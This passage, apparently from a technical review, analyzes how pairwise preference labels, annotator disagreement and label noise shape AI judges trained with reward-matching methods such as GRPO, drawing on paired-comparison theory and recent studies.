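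Coefficients for sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable, because random choices score higher on small sets. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin makes a quarter of all triads circular on average, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5 for five answers but only about 0.03 for 100. A high coefficient also doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that invents a random ranking and sticks to it scores 1. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also checked whether a model produced the same ranking on separate runs. In tasks about housing services and emergency care, a Llama model had the highest coefficients, but a Qwen model had the most stable rankings.

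A dataset with only two answers per prompt contains no triads at all. Its labels can't fail this test, however inconsistent the annotators are.

### Can consistent people produce circular choices?

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people make circular choices in a predictable way. Participants chose between pairs of gambles from a series that ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1 in 24. People tended to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighboring gambles, whose chances looked much alike, but the better chance when they compared the two ends of the series, where the chances clearly differed. Tversky showed each pair 20 times to eight participants, whom he had selected from 18 because they showed signs of this pattern in an earlier session.

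Later researchers disputed whether these cycles exceed chance. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data with a corrected statistical test and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one participant. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that even a real violation doesn't prove that anyone held a circular preference, because a person might switch between several orderings that are each consistent. They reviewed Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and found that many of the results fit this explanation.

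A group of people with fixed opinions can produce the same pattern. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority labels form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce those labels, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes gives all three answers the same score. A judge that compares two answers at a time could learn all three labels, but its choices would not identify a best answer.

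Researchers can test Regenwetter and colleagues' explanation because, for any mixture of consistent orderings, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) cannot exceed 1. For the three annotators, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. If people chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and some of them would have to be choosing in circles.

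### What one label per pair cannot show

Pooling different people's choices can also hide firm preferences. In 1952 Bradley and Terry described two tasters who compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each judging every pair five times. The first taster chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Over both tasters the diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which looks like indifference. But by Bradley's test, if the tasters had the same preferences, a difference this large between them would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The disagreement could be detected only because the records showed who had made each choice.

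Many preference datasets have no such records, or only one vote per pair. Enough votes on a pair do reveal how preferences split. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies this distribution of choices as the basic information in comparisons, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes on a single pair reveal only the share of voters who chose each answer. A 50–50 split could come from unsure people who each choose either answer half the time, from two equally large camps with firm preferences, or from people who see no difference but have to pick an answer because the form offers no tie. Developers might average out the noise in the first case, personalize answers in the second and ask more questions in the third. However, no statistical test can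 distinguish these cases, no matter how many anonymous votes developers collect.

Asking annotators the same question twice separates those who are unsure from those who firmly disagree with each other, because only the unsure contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves measures lasting disagreement exactly. This assumes that only stable tastes link a person's first and second choices. If annotators remember and repeat their first answers, the method overstates lasting disagreement. Detecting people with no preference also requires giving them the option to say so.

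Diagnosing a single pair takes far more data than the few votes per pair in most preference datasets. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 ordinary votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeated votes and 64 votes with a "no preference" option. Repeated votes are therefore more useful for estimating lasting disagreement across a whole dataset.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, proving that a class of methods covering most practical learning algorithms can't use anonymous labels to reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary. Two labels from the same person, even on different prompts, get around the problem, so recording which annotator gave each label would help.

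Collecting votes on more pairs doesn't always solve the problem either. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each person scores an answer by adding up its features, such as detail or warmth, using personal weights. It then considers two equal camps with exactly opposite weights. If someone in the first camp chooses answer A with probability s, someone in the second chooses it with probability 1 − s, so the average is 50%. This holds for every pair, however strong the preferences are. If each person makes only one binary choice, even data from infinitely many people can't distinguish the two camps from a population of indifferent people.

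Asking each person to choose one of three answers can reveal the camps. Suppose there are two camps of equal size, and the first gives the answers scores of 2, 0 and −2 while the second gives them −2, 0 and 2. Under the three-answer version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the whole population chooses the answers 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, because each camp usually chooses its favorite over the second answer. Indifferent people would choose each answer 33% of the time.

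Chidambaram and colleagues show that a single choice among three answers is enough if the answers vary sufficiently and people's tastes don't affect which answers they see. They also show that binary choices can work if each person makes many varied ones, though the number needed grows with the number of features. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) therefore overstate the result in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, when they summarize it as showing that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

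The practical gain from offering three options instead of two was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per simulated person. They trained a separate model for each group their method found. For the two opposed personalities, the best of these models' accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with binary choices to 58.4% each with three options. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true personality labels and more data reached 71% to 77%.

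### A diagnosis of designers' choices

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what kind of disagreement a dataset contained before training on it. They recruited two panels of five professional designers to compare images from four generators. The designers judged the images on nine criteria, including typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. For each prompt, they compared all six pairs of images, which produced a ranking of the four images for each designer.

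The researchers ran three tests against a baseline of designers who ranked at random. The first used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that is 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Measure | Random panel | Range over the nine criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between two designers | 0 | 0.103 to 0.224 |
| Average share of votes for the more popular image | 0.688 | 0.723 to 0.767 |
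| Prompts with a majority cycle | 21.1% | 6.2% to 15.0% |

Zhu and colleagues list 0.625 as the random value for the second measure, but that is the chance of a 3–2 vote. The average majority share under random voting is 0.688. For every criterion, at least one of the first two tests still clearly ruled out random ranking. The designers agreed about as much as people do when ranking sushi or movies, and less than people do when judging the quality of photo-style images.

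The cycles are a real example of consistent people producing inconsistent majorities. Zhu and colleagues found no circular triads in any individual designer's choices, although the designers kept comparing until their rankings were settled, which may have removed some. They expected rival factions to produce more cycles than chance, and a weak shared taste to produce fewer. All nine cycle rates were below chance, four of them significantly, so the researchers concluded that the designers had no factions.

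That conclusion doesn't hold if every designer belongs to one of two camps with fixed rankings. One camp then has at least three of the five votes, so the majority always follows its ranking and no cycle can occur. The positive correlations rule out a three-to-two split between exactly opposite rankings, which would give an average tau of −0.2, but they don't rule out camps that agree on some images and differ on others. Each panel also had one designer who disagreed with the rest more than anyone else did. Repeated ratings could show whether that designer had unusual tastes or was careless.

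Zhu and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on the accuracy any model could reach. They report that a single designer predicts the majority of the other four with an accuracy of 0.741. But their formula divides the larger vote by five, so it counts the designer's own vote toward the majority. Designers who chose by coin toss would score 0.688 under this formula. The actual votes split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. Leaving out each designer's own vote and giving half credit for ties lowers the ceiling to about 0.60.

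The researchers' best trained model agreed with the majority 61.1% of the time. That is 13 points behind a designer by their original ceiling, but about level by the corrected one. The comparison is rough, because the model predicted a majority of five, not four, and 61.1% is the best validation result from several versions. The 61.1% version was given both images together. The best version that scored each image separately, as a scalar reward model does, reached 58.3%.

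Nine existing systems scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, so they were probably 6 to 10 points behind a designer. Three were specialized image scorers, and six were general models prompted to act as judges. The judges often chose by position, picking the same side on 44% to 87% of pairs when the images were swapped. The researchers gave these contradictory verdicts half credit. When a judge chose the same image in both orders, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time.

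### Are language models' own inconsistencies just noise?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies the theory of paired comparison to language models' choices. Seven models repeatedly compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders under four wordings of the prompt.

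The researchers measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over sets of three items. They then simulated the shortfall expected if each item had one score and the inconsistencies came only from sampling. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. When they held the wording and order fixed, every combination showed significant violations. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

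Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several consistent orderings, much as the three annotators did. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models that also allowed for random choices, and this mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. If judges behave this way, a judge could reach opposite verdicts in two rollouts because it applied a different standard in each, even if each standard clearly favors one answer.

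The evidence against a single score with uniform noise is stronger than the evidence for several sets of values. The test doesn't exclude Thurstone's full law, in which some items make more variable impressions than others, although that law can't explain true cycles. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture used only one ordering even though the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity. The fit found several orderings even on factual questions, including an effective 4.9 orderings for one model comparing city populations. Each city has only one population, so these orderings can't be rival values, but they may reflect different ways of guessing.

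## What does a reward for matching one label teach the judge?

Suppose a new annotator labels the two condolence notes each time the judge meets them. A share p of people prefer note A, and the judge chooses A with probability q. The judge earns the reward if it and the annotator both choose A or both choose B, so its expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

The expected reward is linear in q, so unless people split exactly evenly, it is highest when q is either 0 or 1. If more than half of people prefer A, the judge maximizes its expected reward by choosing A every time. When p is 0.6, always choosing A gives an average reward of 0.6, while choosing A in 60% of rollouts, to match the share of people who prefer it, gives only 0.52.

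The best policy is the same whether people split 51/49 or 99/1. The slope of the line, 2p − 1, is 0.02 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so the first takes much longer to learn, but with enough training the judge gives the same verdict with the same certainty. This is defensible for a judge that has to name one winner, but the verdict doesn't show the size of the majority. If the verdicts are then used as rewards to train a chatbot, an answer that 51% of people prefer gets the same reward as one that 99% prefer.

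Scalar reward models usually learn from a different penalty, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. If p is the probability that the label favors the first response and q is the model's estimate of it, the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. A model that predicts 60% for a 60/40 pair therefore does better than one that predicts 99%, because the penalty for confident mistakes is so large. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested fell short of this optimum.

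### Random errors weaken the signal

If each label has the same flip rate e, whichever answer the annotator meant to choose, the slope of the expected reward becomes (1 − 2e)(2p − 1). At a flip rate of 20%, a 60/40 pair produces labels that split 56/44, and the slope is 60% of its original size. The expected reward is still highest when the judge always chooses A. The slope reaches zero when e is one half, and its sign reverses above that.

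Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if, for any given prediction, its values over all the possible labels add up to a constant. Unlike cross-entropy, label matching is symmetric, because a judge that chooses A with probability q has an expected loss of 1 − q if the label is A and q if it is B, which add up to 1. The theorem states that the classifier with the lowest symmetric loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on uniformly noisy ones, provided that the flip rate is below one half when there are two classes. The symmetric loss they tested, mean absolute error, is twice the expected label-matching loss.

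In one of their experiments, networks sorted film reviews into positive and negative, a two-class task like judging. With clean training labels, both losses gave 88.1% accuracy. After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, accuracy fell to 64.7% with cross-entropy and 73.5% with mean absolute error. The symmetric loss helped, but accuracy still fell by almost 15 points because the theorem describes the best possible classifier, not the one that a finite amount of training produces. In theory, cross-entropy should also tolerate random flips, since a model that predicts 56% for a 60/40 pair still favors A. Its larger drop in accuracy probably comes from fitting individual wrong labels.

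The theory also covers differences of opinion if we treat the majority's choice as the correct label and each minority vote as a flipped label. The flip rate then varies from pair to pair but never exceeds one half. When the rate varies, Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee also requires that some classifier could reach zero loss on the clean labels. Here, that means some judge could pick the majority's choice on every pair.

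Errors that favor one side are more dangerous because they can reverse the majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer the restrained note, but a quarter of those people skim and pick the warmer note because it is longer. If nobody makes the opposite mistake, only 45% of the labels favor the restrained note, and the reward teaches the judge to choose the warmer one.

### What GRPO maximizes

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it doesn't simply maximize the expected reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives what several training methods maximize. Let t be the probability that the judge gives the labeled verdict. REINFORCE maximizes t. GRPO with large groups maximizes the arcsine of the square root of t, a result that *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves. Rejection sampling, which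 fine-tunes the model only on its own rollouts that match the label, maximizes something close to the logarithm of t.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions, because a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum with all of them, a t of 1 on every question. They assume that each question has a fixed set of correct answers. If the label depends on which annotator supplied it, the functions can have different optima. The logarithm gives the cross-entropy formula again, whose optimum is q = p. For GRPO, the arcsines of √q and √(1 − q) add up to a constant, so the objective is symmetric in Ghosh and colleagues' sense and the best policy still gives the majority's choice every time.

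| Method | What training raises | Push when t = 0.5 | Push when t = 0.05 | Best q if 60% of labels are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | t | 0.25 | 0.05 | 100% |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √t | 0.50 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Rejection sampling | log t | 0.50 | 0.95 | 60% |

The push is how much one label changes the log-odds of the labeled verdict, assuming very large groups. A judge trained by rejection sampling could learn to split its rollouts 60/40, even though it learns from the same check of verdict against label. GRPO favors the majority label at any group size, because swapping the label reverses every advantage. Over many annotators, the average push is therefore 2p − 1 times the push from an A label, where p is the share of annotators who choose A.

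The penalty for drifting from the original model can keep a judge from becoming certain. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives where GRPO settles when the label is fixed: the log-odds of matching it equal the original model's log-odds plus 1/(βσ), where β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If labels vary between annotators, the added term is multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the share of annotators who prefer response A. With β at 0.04, a judge that starts out undecided on a pair that annotators split 51/49 in favor of A would end up choosing A about 76% of the time. With β at 0.001, the value Hu, He and colleagues (2026) use to train a judge in *CE-RM*, it would choose A practically every time. On a 60/40 pair, it would choose A practically every time at either value, so the penalty preserves information only about very close splits.

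Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort rewards designed to elicit honest probabilities. In *AlphaBet* (2026), this division made a forecasting model's stated probabilities too extreme, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

### One label, seen repeatedly

In practice, training rarely uses a new annotator each time a pair comes up. The dataset stores one label per pair, so training scores the judge against the same label every time. For that pair, p is effectively 1 or 0, and the judge gets the full reward for reproducing the stored label, even if most annotators would have chosen the other response.

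A judge can still learn the majority's preference from similar pairs. Suppose 100 training pairs each compare a restrained note with a warmer one, and 60 of the labels favor the restrained note. If the judge applies one rule to every pair, it does best by always choosing the restrained note, which matches 60 labels. But if it can recognize each pair by its details, it could match all 100 labels without learning which kind of note most people prefer.

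Neural networks can memorize labels, which *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a particular problem when the labels are noisy. According to research reviewed in *ChronoSelect* (2025), networks usually learn simple patterns that hold across the data first and only later fit the labels that contradict them.

A similar sequence occurs when models learn mathematics through reinforcement learning. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. At first, the model's most common answer became more accurate on both correctly and wrongly labeled problems. Later, accuracy kept rising on the correctly labeled problems but lagged on the others. If judges learn the same way, a judge may be closest to the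 majority's view partway through training, while its reward is still rising.

Yang and colleagues also point out that a wrong label does active harm only if some rollout produces it. If a math problem's reference answer is a number the model never gives, every rollout scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A judge has only two verdicts to choose from, so it will usually give the wrong one in some rollouts. If it chooses A 90% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight rollouts will choose B. If the label is mistakenly B, training then reinforces whatever reasoning led to that verdict. Wrong labels can even be easier to learn than correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model earned more reward on wrong math labels than on correct ones because the wrong labels matched its own errors.

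These findings come from work on images and mathematics. Judges may memorize less because they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and that reasoning has to work for many pairs. They may instead learn to write plausible reasons for whatever verdict matches the label.

### The pairs that push hardest

The size of GRPO's update also depends on how divided the judge's rollouts are. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update on one question is the product of two factors. The first is the average direction that makes correct rollouts more likely minus the average direction that makes incorrect ones more likely. The second is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(q(1 − q)) for a judge that chooses A in a share q of its rollouts, whichever answer the label favors.

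| Verdicts in a group of eight | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lone rollout that matches a surprising label receives a large advantage, but the pair's rollouts together push the judge less than an evenly split group would. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this emphasis on evenly split groups but doesn't remove it. A group split seven to one pushes 66% as hard as an even one under GRPO, and 44% as hard under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division.

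Bay and Yearick conclude that a model learns the most from a split group. This is reasonable in mathematics, where the checker is right and a split shows the model can solve the problem but not reliably. It also makes sense for a preference pair that is hard to judge but that careful people agree on. But if the judge is split because people disagree, the label it learns from is close to random.

If an A label is coded as +1 and a B label as −1, the labels on a 60/40 pair have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, while those on a 95/5 pair have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The mean is the signal, since it reflects the majority's preference, and the standard deviation is the noise, since it measures how far a single label typically falls from the mean. On the 60/40 pair, averaging about 24 independent labels would reduce the noise to the size of the signal. On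 the 95/5 pair, the signal is already about twice as large as the noise in one label.

To combine both effects, suppose the judge's rollouts split evenly on the 60/40 pair and seven to one on the 95/5 pair. Over many annotators, the 60/40 pair would push the judge toward the majority's choice with an average strength of 0.10 and random variation of 0.49, compared with 0.30 and 0.14 for the 95/5 pair. The 60/40 pair would move the judge more at each step, but mostly at random.

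It is less certain how often the judge splits on the same pairs as people, since the prompted judge that Zhang and colleagues tested was about as decisive on MultiPref's divided pairs as on the rest. Training may make the two match more often. Once the judge has learned a clear pair, its rollouts agree and that pair stops producing updates. The chance that all eight rollouts agree is under 1% when the judge is evenly split, 43% when it chooses A 90% of the time, and 92% when it chooses A 99% of the time. On a contested pair, labels on similar pairs keep pushing the judge in opposite directions, so its rollouts may stay divided. Contested pairs could then produce a growing share of the updates, unless the judge memorizes their labels.

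### Filters that favor difficult pairs

Many developers discard questions on which all rollouts earn the same reward, because those questions produce no update. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, replaces them with others until the batch is full. *RubricRM* (2026), which trains a judge of generated images with GRPO, also discards these questions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers of reasoning models filter before training begins, keeping only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

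These filters save computing time and do little harm in mathematics. On preference data, they replace pairs whose labels the judge already predicts with pairs whose labels it doesn't, so a training run of the same length repeats the contested pairs more often.

Keeping only the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label also concentrates label errors. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the judge identifies the better answer 80% of the time, whether or not the label is right. It will disagree with 20% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, so about 31% of the pairs kept will have wrong labels, compared with 10% of all pairs. *LORE* (2025), which trains a model to rate search results, keeps every item the model gets right in fewer than five of eight attempts, only some of those it gets right five to seven times, and none of those it gets right all eight times.

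Some developers also remove the most suspicious items. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) drops problems that a strong model always fails, because these are often ambiguous or mislabeled. *Judging the Justification* (2026), which trains judges without GRPO, discards pairs on which every sampled verdict differs from the label.

Hu and colleagues filter out pairs that are too easy as well as pairs with doubtful labels. From a dataset of about 80,000 pairs, they first kept about 29,000 on which a small model agreed with the label at most 60% of the time. They then drew a balanced sample of 12,000 and had a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, write three sets of criteria for each pair and score the answers several times under each set. They kept the roughly 5,700 pairs for which, under at least one set, every score for the preferred answer beat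 every score for the other. This second filter should remove many label errors, but it also removes defensible human choices that the stronger model didn't share.

### A judge of stories

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained with reinforcement learning partly on pairs that an earlier filter had rejected. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs, each with two continuations of the same story, without giving reasons. To get reasoning for the judge to imitate, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every pair in both orders. They kept its reasoning only if its verdict matched the screenwriter's both times, which left about 1,400 pairs for the first stage of training.

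The researchers used the other pairs, roughly two thirds of the total, for reinforcement learning. On each, Gemini had either changed its verdict when the order of the stories was swapped or disagreed with the screenwriter. Gemini must have misjudged some of these pairs, and the judge could learn from them what screenwriters notice. Others are probably close calls or mistakes by the screenwriter. The researchers treated all of these labels as "gold" and added pairs on which several language models agreed in both orders.

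Their reward also gives extra weight to surprising labels. A verdict that matches the label earns +1 and any other earns −1, but they multiply these rewards by a factor that depends on the rollout's confidence, measured by how predictable its words are.

| Rollout | Matches the label | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Uncertain | +1.5 | −1.0 |

They then subtract the group's mean but, unlike standard GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. With these weights, swapping a label can change the size of the push as well as its direction. Suppose the rollouts that choose story A are confident and those that choose B are uncertain. An A label rewards the A rollouts by 1.5 more than the B rollouts, whereas a B label rewards the B rollouts by 3 more than the A rollouts. If 60% of annotators prefer A and each label comes from a new annotator, the average push would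 be toward B. It would favor A only if more than two thirds of annotators preferred A. The weighting might usefully keep the judge from becoming certain about contested pairs, but it also doubles the effect of a mistaken label that contradicts a confident verdict.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless improved the judge. On 500 new pairs labeled by screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter version's agreement rose from 63.1% to 68.3%, and two smaller versions gained 4.9 and 6.3 points. Gemini agreed with the screenwriters 60.0% of the time, and a scalar reward model the same size as the largest judge agreed 54.1% of the time. These gains don't show that the rejected pairs were good training data, because the judge also learned from pairs labeled by language models. An appendix to the paper describes the reinforcement learning data as coming only from those models. Training one judge on each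 source separately would show how much the screenwriters' rejected labels contributed.

### Reasoning models and human disagreement

If rewarding a single correct answer favors certainty, models trained that way might be poor at predicting how people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models to predict what share of annotators would give a particular label. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions with conventional chat models built on the same base models. The tests covered 60 settings that varied the model size, type of reasoning and form of the prompt. They used five datasets: one on hate speech, three on emotions in online posts, and HelpSteer2.

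Error here is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. On items with strong disagreement, where the minority made up at least a third of the annotators, the reasoning models were closer than the conventional models in only 18% of matched comparisons, compared with 62% on random samples. Leaning toward certainty may explain both results, since it reduces the error on the many items where annotators mostly agree. On the HelpSteer2 pairs with strong disagreement, the reasoning models were off by an average of 24 percentage points when the prompt included no examples. Conventional models were off by 20 points when they reasoned step by step and 27 when they didn't, so reasoning in itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

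Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's answer relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the conventional model's answer took their different backgrounds into account. They suggest that training on mathematics and code encourages this assumption.

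This evidence about judges is indirect, because Ni and colleagues tested general reasoning models rather than judges trained on preference labels. The four smaller models had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, without reinforcement learning of their own, so other differences in training could explain some of the gap. A fairer test would use pairs with many votes to compare the same judge before and after it is trained to match labels.

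In the same experiments, the researchers either asked a model for the most likely label ten times and used the frequency of each answer as the predicted share, or asked it for a percentage directly. The stated percentage was closer to the real split in 98.3% of comparisons on the items with strong disagreement and 92.5% on random samples, although repeated sampling was better at identifying the majority's label. So if seven of a judge's ten rollouts choose A, that is weak evidence that about 70% of people would.

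## How much label error can the training withstand?

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers know the right answers and can swap some of them for wrong ones. They train one model on the original labels and another on the corrupted ones, then test both on new problems. Several such studies in 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct labels, but a closer look at the data in 2026 overturned part of that conclusion.

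### Early reports of robustness

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training on a single math problem could improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model about as much as training on 1,209 problems did. That problem's label is slightly wrong, since the recorded answer is 12.8 and the exact value is about 12.7.

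In an appendix experiment, the labels of the full set were corrupted by adding or subtracting small numbers and changing signs. For comparison, a model was trained with a format reward, given for any final answer that a program can read, right or wrong.

| Training with GRPO | MATH-500 | Average of six math tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Format reward only | 65.0% | 28.7% |
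| 90% wrong labels | 67.8% | 31.2% |
| 60% wrong labels | 71.8% | 34.6% |
| Original labels | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The model kept nearly all of its improvement when 60% of the labels were wrong, but much of that improvement came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. The starting model often failed to present its answer in the required form, and the format reward alone raised the average score by 11.1 points. Beyond that, training added 7.2 points with the original labels, 5.9 with 60% of the labels wrong and 2.5 with 90% wrong. The scores also appear to come from each run's best checkpoint, which would hide any damage that developed later in training.

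Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang describe two more of these results in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a model trained entirely on wrong labels scored within 5% of one trained on correct labels when both were tested on MATH-500. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), researchers flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random, and accuracy on the same test still improved by 67%.

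### Were the wrong labels really wrong?

Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels behind the *Spurious Rewards* result. These were answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that an automatic checker had marked incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset recorded only one, and sometimes the checker failed to match a right answer written in a different form.

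To clean the data, the researchers had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program and then GPT-5 compared the supposedly wrong labels with these lists. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-5's comparisons by hand and found no mistakes. Still, if only 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were actually correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or some correct labels remain in the data. If some remain, the experiments understate the damage.

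They then trained the same Qwen model with GRPO for three passes through the data. Compared with training on correct labels, training on the cleaned wrong labels lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition and 8.5 on the AMC competition. The resulting model did no better than one trained with a format reward. When the labels were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

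The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels did better than the starting model, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Five variants of GRPO, including one that received the true error rate, failed to close the gap when half the labels were wrong.

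The two sides disagree less about moderate label corruption than the paper titles suggest. Wang and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.3 points with 60% wrong labels, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with 50%. They mainly disagree about training on labels that are all wrong, where the cleaned data is better evidence.

### Human mistakes in database queries

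Planted errors may behave differently from the ones people make. Zhu and Kang therefore also studied BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions, each paired with a database query that a person wrote to answer it. They took 600 training questions at random. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled the two disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 queries, or 62%.

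They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected labels. A model earned a reward of 1 when its query returned the same results as the labeled query. On a test set that others had already corrected, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels.

The errors in this experiment are closer to those in preference data because many came from ambiguous questions and complicated databases, where people tend to make similar mistakes. The important difference is that two careful people could nearly always agree on the correct query, but might never agree on a contested preference pair.

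### Models that memorize wrong answers

The damage also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They replaced a share of the correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, test scores stayed close to those from clean training in most settings. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong labels. The Llama models declined once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen on the graph puzzles.

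The likely reason is that Llama was memorizing individual answers. A model that reasons its way to correct answers should earn less reward as more labels become wrong, but on mathematics Llama earned almost the same reward however many labels were wrong. It also learned its training problems suspiciously fast. With only eight problems, Llama came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialized in mathematics took 302.

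Rahman and colleagues then had a language model check whether the reasoning in correct responses supported the final answer. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's did.

Comparing two model families can't isolate the cause because they differ in many ways, so the researchers changed Llama before the reinforcement learning. They trained its base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. After this, Llama improved on the tests even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Training on the problems alone wasn't enough at that level of noise. This supports the view that a model needs some ability in a subject before it can learn from bad labels, although the preparation also changed Llama's style of reasoning.

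### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out mathematically what noisy rewards do to a model trained with GRPO. Their result depends on one number:

J = (chance that a correct answer earns the reward) − (chance that a wrong answer earns it).

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

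Under GRPO, the average difference in advantage between a correct answer and a wrong one is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Let b be the probability that the model answers wrongly. In the simplest case, with one correct answer and one wrong one, b changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear. At zero there is no consistent movement in either direction, and below zero the wrong answers take over.

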